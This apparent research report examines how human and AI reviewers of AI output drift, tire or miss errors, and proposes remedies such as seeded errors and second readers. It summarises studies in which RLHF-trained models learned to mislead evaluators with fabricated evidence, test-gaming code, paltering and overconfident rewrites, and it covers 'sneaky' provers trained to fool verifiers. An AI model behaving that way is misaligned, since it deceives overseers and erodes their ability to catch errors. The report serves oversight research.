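Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters' tastes could explain why models overuse certain words. They first compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one trained only to predict text and the other also trained to follow instructions and match human preferences. Both versions continued the same 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the first version's text and 51.4 times in the second's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

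Human feedback is only one of the differences between the two versions, so Juzek and Ward also ran a rating experiment. They chose 30 pairs of abstracts with the same content and nearly the same length, one with many of the suspect words and one with few. They left out abstracts containing any of the 21 best-known AI words. They recruited 400 participants from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they removed careless responses, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the abstract with more of the suspect words.

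This preference was statistically significant in the main test, but that test treated every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and between pairs, gave the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 49% to 55% and includes 50%, which would mean no preference. Human feedback may explain some of the overused words, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

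Even a preference this small could matter, because training can enlarge it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the mathematics. If raters choose one answer over another with probability p, a reward model that fits their choices exactly will score the two answers this far apart:

Δr = ln(p / (1 − p))

As in Clark and colleagues' experiment with short forms, β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original choices. If training reaches the ideal balance, then:

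odds of the favoured answer after training = odds before × exp(Δr / β)

Stiennon and colleagues used values of β between 0.05 and 0.35. Suppose that before training, a model produces two versions of an abstract equally often, one with many AI words and one with few. The table shows how often it would produce the version with many AI words after training. The second row uses a preference of 46.6%, which Juzek and Ward found for pairs where the version with more AI words included "nuanced".

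| Raters who prefer the version with more AI words | After training, β = 0.35 | After training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 52.4% | 57% | 87% |
| 46.6% | 40% | 6% |

These figures combine results from unrelated studies, and real training rarely reaches the ideal balance. But they show that a shift of a few points in what raters like could greatly change a model's style, in either direction.

The lower preference for "nuanced" suggests that familiarity might sometimes slow the loop down. Juzek and Ward noticed it only after the experiment, and suspect that the word stood out to participants. They saw something similar with "delve" in an earlier study. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* suggests that people may avoid both words because they are well known as signs of ChatGPT. A rater who has learned to recognise such words may be tired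 of them and mark down answers that contain them.

Raters also come across AI writing outside work. The Reuters Institute's article describes research that found words ChatGPT overuses became more common in conversational podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release. A rater could therefore get used to these words without rating any answers, which would make it harder to attribute a change in ratings to the job.

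### When the model changes and the raters don't

Reviewers can miss more errors after a model goes through a round of training, even if they are just as careful as before. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from the same model before and after this training. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test.

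The researchers counted how often people approved an answer that was wrong:

| Task | What training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Answers that people judging this kind of task would accept | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Answers that chatbot users in general would prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

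Misses rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, while the share of correct answers barely changed. To make the comparison fair, the researchers counted only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

The raters' own adaptation can't easily explain the rise, because the same people judged both versions without knowing which was which, and nobody saw a question twice. They didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the passages for both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

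After training, the model's answers were harder to fault. It had already made up evidence before training, but some of that evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant, and people found the later evidence more convincing. Its arguments for wrong answers also contradicted themselves less often. Its wrong programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to write. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the earlier program often failed the first test.

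These were small models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern, and again the change was in the model. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses received a perfect satisfaction rating, a large increase. But in a test about products for sale, the training also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

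An update to the agent could also explain a fall in the engineer's hit rate. If the agent received an update in week six, the new version's errors could be more convincing without being more frequent. The hit rate would then fall that week, before the engineer had time to get used to the new version.

### Do raters' standards change?

Stiennon and colleagues worried that raters' criteria would shift as they gained experience and as new raters joined, which they called "labeler drift". To check for it, most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a model trained to imitate them but not trained on ratings. A change over time in how often raters chose the model's summaries would probably have meant that their preferences had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant, apart from ordinary noise.

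This is good evidence against a large change in what these raters liked overall. But neither summary came from a model trained on ratings, so the check could easily have missed raters growing fond of such models' style.

The check is also poor at detecting carelessness. In one of the project's evaluations, raters preferred a large imitation model's summaries to the human-written ones 43% of the time. If half the raters had started choosing at random, that figure would have risen only to 46.5%. In a batch of 300 comparisons, a difference that small would be hard to tell from chance.

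The researchers also gave these raters more training and regular feedback than most raters get, and dismissed the least accurate ones. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Raters who get no feedback on their accuracy may drift more.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) provides more direct evidence of changing standards, although it comes from people writing their own criteria rather than paid raters. Nine practitioners spent up to 40 minutes building automatic checks for a model that picked out names of people and things from tweets. As they graded its answers, five reinterpreted their criteria to fit what the model was doing. Two of them had first marked an answer as bad if any item in it wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often the model included other words, they wanted to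 require only that *most* items were proper nouns.

An engineer could change in the same way. In week one, they accept "tested" only if the agent ran the whole program. By week ten, after dozens of reports in which the word meant less, they may accept a partial test as normal. They would not feel that they were missing errors, because they would no longer count a partial test as one. To measure this, a researcher would have to define what counts as an error in advance and keep that definition fixed.

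But changing a criterion isn't always a mistake. The practitioners were still working out what they wanted, and the original rule may have been too strict. The same five also wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, which would make grading stricter. All of this happened within one session and concerned what the model did rather than how it wrote.

### Telling drift from noise

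People often disagree with their own earlier ratings, even over a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. They were more consistent when they had first called one response "much better" (73.9%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%). Much of the difference between a rater's choices in week one and week ten may therefore be noise, and drift would have to show up as a change in a consistent direction.

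In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In one, a rater scored the same exchange ("Hello", followed by a greeting from the model) 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases.

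These errors don't simply cancel out, because the less consistent half of the raters judged requests to be less harmful than the other half did, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Wording clearly affects ratings, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether people became less consistent or more lenient with experience, so these results aren't evidence of drift.

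The paper goes beyond these measurements by proposing four types of response, from having no real opinion to having a genuine preference, and recommends treating each differently in training. The researchers classified 57% of 44 inconsistent ratings as "no real opinion", but this relied on their own interpretation of why people had changed their answers. They leave open whether filtering ratings this way would produce a better reward model.

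A small check in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) comes closer to measuring adaptation, because its two annotators saw the same stylistic habit repeatedly. They read passages from research papers and marked uses of antithesis, such as "rather than", that they found annoying. If repetition makes a habit seem normal, they should have marked fewer over time. One annotator's rate stayed flat after the first fifth of the passages. The other's was flat within each of two batches, labelled on different days, but rose between them from 5.6% to 10.0% of passages from 2026 papers.

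Neither result fits the idea that people stop noticing a style they see often, at least over a few sessions. But this is weak evidence, because there were only two people and both were looking for the habit. The jump between batches also points to a problem for longer studies, because a change of day alone may shift someone's standard.

### Tired raters

Raters can also get worse within a session, whatever they are rating. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined 2,571 people who each labelled 200 small pictures of things like cats and trucks. Only 18 became less accurate by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the task, and nine of those had failed too many attention checks.

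The researchers then picked three of the 18 because their accuracy changed in clear patterns. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse. Another had a brief lapse and recovered. The researchers based simulated experts on these three to test a system that decides when to hand a case to a person. The simulations therefore show that the system can cope with a declining expert, but not how common decline is. Decline was rare in the full group (0.7%), although naming a cat is much easier than finding a false claim in a report.

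Tiredness may also make people raise more false alarms instead of missing more errors. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. If raters were simply getting used to a style, we would expect them to become more lenient, not to flag more sound work.

### Why more raters may not help

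Companies usually deal with unreliable ratings by collecting many of them, so that different raters' mistakes tend to cancel out. This doesn't work if many raters change in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this argument to distress, suggesting that raters who work under strain, perhaps after reading violent material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional comfort. Their paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but presents no data from raters.

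The same reasoning would apply to raters who have got used to an idiom. If f is the share of ratings that come from people who have changed, and δ is how far their preference has moved, the overall preference moves by:

f × δ

Suppose that 20% of ratings come from people who now choose the answer in the model's style 65% of the time instead of 50%. The overall preference for that style rises from 50% to 53%. Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same mix of people would measure the 53% more precisely, but not reduce the shift.

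Raters who share an employer, instructions and working conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This figure is only an illustration, because the true correlation among raters is unknown.

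Agreement between raters wouldn't reveal the problem, because people who have changed in the same way still agree. Companies often test a reward model by comparing its predictions with ratings kept out of training. If those ratings come from the same people, the reward model will seem accurate even though it has learned their mistakes.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) gives an example of people agreeing on wrong answers, though in this case it was because they had less information. Three people labelled records of agents' work, with an agreement score of 0.877, where 1 is perfect. An automatic checker with access to what the agents' tools had returned gave a different label from the majority in 18 cases. The researchers examined these cases and judged the checker right in 16 and the majority right in none. The other two were unclear.

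### Training with automatic checks and AI graders

Raters who get used to a model's way of writing can't affect the parts of training where a program checks the answers, as it often does for mathematics and code. But the program has to check them well. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment used an automatic reward, and people still approved far more wrong programs after the training. The researchers had designed the reward to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. When they rewarded a model for true correctness instead, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often.

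Automatic checks also leave out the people who might mark down an answer because they couldn't follow it. Together with the pressure on length, this could make the idiom stronger and give the engineer more to get used to.

Raters' judgements can also affect a model after a company switches to automatic checks. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still rely on human preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the training of Tulu 3, which ended with a stage that used automatically checkable rewards. The model had already been trained on preferences by then, and one component of the last stage started out as a reward model trained on preference data.

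Many of the preferences used for Tulu 3 came from GPT-4o rather than from people. An AI grader doesn't get tired, and if nobody updates it, its standards can't drift with experience. But a grader trained on human ratings may reproduce those raters' tastes for as long as it is in use. Replacing it with a newer version could also change the standard suddenly, much as a change of staff would.

AI graders can be very lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), researchers had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs and then judge each other's feedback. Most models recognised more than 96% of the sound feedback but typically less than 25% of the faulty feedback. A grader that flagged 25% of faulty work and 4% of sound work would have a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 1.2. It would be about as sensitive as the engineer who had lost discrimination by week ten, but far more lenient. These models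 date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The results can also depend heavily on the choice of AI grader and its instructions. In the study of tool-using agents, agreement between AI graders and the human majority ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations of model and prompt. The choice of grader mattered less in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which used AI judges to decide which of two legal answers was better. Using a different judge's labels reversed only 1.2% of the preferences. However, AI judges that share a blind spot would also agree, as people would.

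## How to measure the decline and how to prevent it

An experiment could separate the effect of getting used to an AI model's way of writing from the effects of growing trust and lost skill. Two groups of reviewers would practise on text written in different styles, with everything else kept the same.

### Training readers on different idioms

Researchers would recruit programmers who are new to two agents, A and B, whose writing styles clearly differ. Each programmer would be randomly assigned to read 200 reports over ten weeks, all in A's style or all in B's. The reports would describe the same work, with the same faults, and both groups would learn equally often which reports had been wrong. The groups would therefore have equal practice at reviewing and equal reason to trust what they read.

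Afterwards, both groups would review new reports in A's idiom, B's idiom and plain English, with equal time for each. The researchers would put the same seeded errors (known mistakes placed on purpose) into all three versions at the same rate, but each reader would see any one error only once. A similar test before the ten weeks would show how much each person had changed:

| Explanation | Practised idiom | Other idiom | Plain English |
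|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording hides errors | d′ falls | No change | No change |
| Familiar wording makes readers more lenient | c rises | No change | No change |
| Learning the idiom helps | d′ rises | No change | No change |
| Complacency | More misses | More misses | More misses |
| Lost skill | d′ falls | d′ falls | d′ falls |

Trust could confound these predictions, because someone who has seen A do well may check less carefully whenever a report sounds like A. To test for this, the researchers could make the practice reports much more reliable for half of each group. If only that half became more lenient towards the style it had practised on, trust would be the better explanation.

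Suppose that readers who practised A's idiom have a d′ of 1.3 on reports in that idiom and 1.6 on reports in B's. Readers who practised B's idiom have a d′ of 1.5 on A's and 1.2 on B's. The average effect of having practised an idiom is then:

½[(1.3 − 1.5) + (1.2 − 1.6)] = −0.3

Each pair of round brackets compares the two groups on the same reports, so the result doesn't depend on whether one idiom is harder to read. It also doesn't depend on which group has the better programmers, because that group's advantage would raise one bracket and lower the other by the same amount.

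Practice could have two opposite effects that average out to near zero. It might help readers check a claim like "verified red" but make them overlook a real fault that the agent disclosed in odd wording. The researchers would therefore need to test both kinds of error, along with wrong numbers in plain sentences, and should report the results for each separately.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, offers a useful model for placing the errors. It uses four versions of each paper. One has no added errors, so researchers can measure false alarms. The other three contain four errors each, and together these 12 errors cover four types at three levels of severity. Spreading them over three copies keeps errors fairly rare in each.

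With so few errors per reader, some readers will catch all of them. Someone who catches five out of five has a hit rate of 1, which makes d′ infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, giving a hit rate of 5.5/6, or 0.92.

### Why a team wouldn't notice by itself

A team that wants to know whether its own reviewers are getting worse needs far more errors than it is likely to have. Let p₁ be the share of errors that the reviewers miss at first and p₂ the share they miss later. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, and a 5% risk of seeing a change when there is none, the number of seeded errors needed in each period is about:

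n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise in misses from 20% to 30%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 seeded errors for each miss rate. At five seeded errors a week, the team would need 58 weeks to measure each rate. With only ten weeks for each, it would collect 50 responses per rate, and the smallest rise it could reliably detect would be from 20% to about 45%.

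Even for a large AI company, five seeded errors a week is realistic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that people at Anthropic manually review about 50 records of internal agents' work each week, chosen from those that AI monitors have flagged. Making one record in ten a test would produce five seeded errors.

The calculation also treats every response as independent, although a careless reviewer is likely to miss several errors. If ten reviewers each see 29 seeded errors, and responses from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the 290 responses contain about as much information as 121 independent ones. Comparing people with their own earlier results removes lasting differences between them, but responses to the same error are also correlated, because some errors are easier to catch than others.

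*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared several ways of running AI code review on the same eight cases with planted defects. One apparent improvement disappeared after a correction for multiple results coming from the same case. If each case counts as one observation, a method that won in five cases and lost in none would still have a p-value of 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Airport security has the same difficulty with small samples. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining many test results before judging any one screener. A study can avoid the long wait for enough results by recruiting more people. With 40 readers in each group and ten seeded errors per reader in each idiom, the experiment described above would produce 400 responses for every combination of group and idiom.

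### Remedies and their costs

Several remedies would be useful whichever explanation is right, so a team can try them without waiting for that experiment. The time estimates below assume that a full review takes ten minutes.

| Remedy | What it could help with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Unknown misses, and leniency when errors are rare | 50 minutes a week for five reviews, plus preparation |
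| Hidden repeats | Changing standards | A few extra reviews a week |
| A second reader who is new to the agent | Errors that familiarity hides | Twice the review time |
| Rotation between models | Familiarity with one idiom | New vocabulary after every switch |
| Evidence before the summary | Persuasive wording | Up to a full review each time |
| AI critics | Too much work for people to check | Running costs, and false alarms to sort out |
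| Rewriting into plain English | Wording that is hard to follow | Little money, but some distorted claims |
| Training for legibility | Wording that is hard to follow | Possibly lower accuracy, and only a developer can do it |

### Seeded errors

Many airports already use seeded errors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The system gives screeners feedback and records how many of these threats they find. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

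Screeners at the airport in the study detected 88% of the fake threats on average, but the fakes didn't always look real. Screeners rated 600 of the images, and the researchers estimated that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to spot fakes could therefore score well and still miss a real bomb.

If a colleague plants a false sentence in an agent's report, regular readers may notice that it doesn't sound like the agent. The reviewers who know the agent's style best would then catch planted errors most easily, so familiarity could seem to improve their reviewing even if it made them miss more of the agent's own errors. It would be safer to put the fault in the work and let the agent report on it in its own words, or to reuse a real overclaim from an earlier project. The team should also count false alarms.

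Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to run such tests on the people who review their agents' work. They point out that American regulators similarly require clinical laboratories to process samples with known but undisclosed results. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has planted failures to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

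Their proposed score is the share of seeded flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. This is a sensible measure of overall safety, but better monitors could improve the score even as reviewers got worse. People also see far less than 0.01% of the agents' activity, so most flaws that the monitors missed would never reach a reviewer. To measure the reviewers, a company would have to put some flaws directly into their queue. Pistillo and colleagues warn that even then the results would probably overstate how well people do in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

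Seeding may also improve detection, though the evidence comes from searching pictures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of the displays. The students found more of the rare Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, with hardly any false alarms. In a second experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the extra displays contained it. By analogy, a team that seeds only missing tests may get better at finding those but no better at finding invented measurements.

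Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result from a simulation of cancer screening. They compared two readers per image with one reader who also saw many extra images containing a target. The extra targets made people more willing to report one, but this also increased false alarms and did not convincingly improve d′. Caruso and colleagues attribute such shifts to people expecting more targets when they see them often. Seeding could therefore help an engineer who has become too lenient, but it may do less for one who no longer notices the clues in familiar wording.

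Making people slow down may not work either. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed in earlier research on rare targets, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the picture the person hadn't looked at.

### Hidden repeats

A team can check whether reviewers' standards are changing, without knowing the right answers, by showing them some old reports again. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of antithesis in research papers, did this with its two annotators. Each batch included 40 early passages they had already seen, mixed in with the rest under new labels. One annotator gave the same answer 76% of the time and the other 84%.

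Such repeats can detect only a fairly large drift. If a reviewer changes their mind on eight of 40 reports, ordinary inconsistency should produce about four changes in each direction. A split of seven to one would not be statistically significant (p = 0.07), so all eight changes would have to go the same way to show drift (p = 0.008).

A changed answer also doesn't show which answer was right. The engineer may accept a report in week ten because they have become careless, or because they have learned what "gated on" means. Repeating reports with known errors would show which explanation is right, as long as the engineer doesn't recognise the reports. Without known errors, repeats can show that the engineer's standards have changed but not that their accuracy has fallen, much like the fixed comparisons OpenAI used to check its raters.

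The drift can also go in the other direction. The first annotator found 11.5% of uses in 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a set labelled later. The paper suggests that this person may have become more sensitive to the phrase.

### New readers and different models

If two readers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% get past both. But readers often miss the same errors. If the second reader catches only half of what the first one missed, 10% get through. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which two searchers tended to miss the same rare targets, while Becker and colleagues cite a later one in which a second searcher helped.

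A second reader should be more useful if they miss different errors from the first reader, so the best partner for the engineer is a strong programmer who has never used the agent.

The pair can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose they review the same reports separately. The engineer finds 12 errors and the newcomer finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The engineer caught 6 of the newcomer's 10, which suggests that the engineer catches about 60% of all errors and that there are about 20 in total (12/0.6). Together they found 16, so about four remain. This method needs no seeded errors, but the estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

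Rotating between agents would give the engineer less time to get used to any one agent's writing. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the benefit may be small because models from different companies share many habits. The engineer would also lose some useful knowledge of how each agent words things. But if an engineer catches more errors after switching to an agent that makes just as many, they may have been missing some before because of familiarity or trust. A model update can also change the writing without the engineer planning a switch, as with Opus 5.5, whose prose is easier to read.

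### Evidence before the summary

Before reading the agent's report, the engineer could open the test log and the changed code and write down what the agent tested. The engineer could then compare a claim such as "tested end to end" with those notes.

Research on AI advice gives some support for this order. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares systems that recommend an answer with systems that help people test hypotheses for themselves. People can do equally well with both, but a recommendation can change how much evidence they require before deciding. With the hypothesis-driven systems, they require about as much evidence as they do without AI.

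*Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for having people and AI judge separately and then combining their answers. In its model, being ready to accept the AI's advice improves the result when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can make it worse when the person is more accurate. An engineer who knows the program well therefore has the most to gain from looking at the evidence before seeing the AI's advice.

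This order takes time, especially when an agent has worked alone for 45 minutes. A quicker version is to pick one important claim at random from each report and trace it back to the log. The engineer would then regularly find out whether this agent's "verified" can be trusted.

### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that looks for errors in another model's work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The study didn't measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging everything as an error.

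All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. This suggests that systems may also miss overclaims, because the main clue that "tested end to end" is false may be that the log contains no such test. A critic needs access to the log as well as the report to detect this.

Critics also miss errors that depend on unwritten rules. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes planted bugs that broke conventions in insurance, tax and other fields. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. In one case, a function estimated interest rates with the wrong formula, but all five AI reviews flagged an assumption about sorting instead and rated the code correct. A familiar problem can similarly distract a human expert from a worse one.

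An AI critic can also skip checks because it has been told that errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts that sometimes contained a wrong financial figure, and could look up the original numbers. When the researchers told it that 2% of drafts were wrong, it looked up nothing for about three quarters of them. With one lookup it caught a third of the errors, and with nine it caught all of them. A team could therefore require the critic to check every figure, whatever the expected error rate.

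In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), participants at a large AI conference preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria. But they thought the AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors, and 49.4% agreed that the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. An AI critic's findings are also written in a model's style, and the engineer still has to read and judge them.

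### Rewriting reports in plain English

A translator like Deng's could spare readers from having to learn the model's way of writing. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgements. But a rewriter can also change the claim that the reviewer is supposed to check.

It can do this in at least three ways:

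- It can correct a sentence that was true. "Converted file is byte-identical to the original" may mean that the program converted nothing. A rewriter that assumes success might write "The file was converted correctly", and the only sign of the fault would be gone.
- It can replace something checkable with something vague. In *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* (2025), a small Llama model changed "2000 people" to "many people". Similarly, "byte-identical" might become "the same", which no longer tells the engineer what to test.
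- It can make a guess sound like a fact. "The timeout probably caused the crash" might become "The timeout caused the crash", so the rewriter has added an overclaim that the agent didn't make.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models change the certainty of a text when they rewrite it. The researchers asked five models to rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, and another model judged whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. Certainty changed in 12.5% to 26.8% of cases when the models simplified radiology sentences for patients, and in 44% to 75% when they rewrote scientific findings as news. Most models increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it.

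Repeated rewriting can make this worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round, and 40% did after five. An agent's findings could also be rewritten several times, for example if one model summarises the log, another writes the report and a third puts it into plain English.

Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty helped only partly. For news rewrites, the share with changed certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. With the instruction to preserve certainty, increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced out, but a single sentence that became too confident can still mislead an engineer who reads it.

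These results depend on an AI judge, although it agreed with the average human opinion better than a typical individual did. Belem and colleagues also didn't test reports by coding agents. Still, the risk is serious enough that a rewriter's version shouldn't replace the original. A safer tool would leave the agent's text as it is and explain phrases such as "gated on" or "verified red" when the reader points at them. The experiment with two idioms carries the same risk, so someone would have to check that all three versions of a report make exactly the same claims.

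### Training models to be easier to check

Developers could also train models to write text that people can check. In the best-known experiment, now mainly of historical interest, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*) first trained a model only to get the right answer to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

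The researchers then added a smaller model, the verifier, and trained it to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The larger model earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on a mixture that included the latest attempts to fool it.

Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct more often. The sneaky solutions became harder to catch, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training for legibility also raised accuracy less than training only for correctness did. The helpful model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness.

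Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of this loss by using one model to solve each problem and another, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of the problems right, and the translated solutions were right for 56.9%. A model trained with a method like the older one got only 22.3% right. The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so a good translation doesn't make the answer more likely to be correct. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

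Other recent work uses models as the readers. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training only for correctness lowered a legibility score by 2.1 points, while training a model to write reasoning that several other models could follow kept the score high, at 94.1. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models parts of 84,000 reasoning texts by 12 models and measured how well the weaker models could finish the task. Texts from the most accurate models and from those that reasoned most efficiently were among the least useful.

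The problem that Kirchner and colleagues described therefore remains, at least for reasoning text. None of these studies followed the same people for weeks, so they don't show whether readers of a more legible model would stay alert for longer. The engineer might get used to a clearer style and learn to skim that too.
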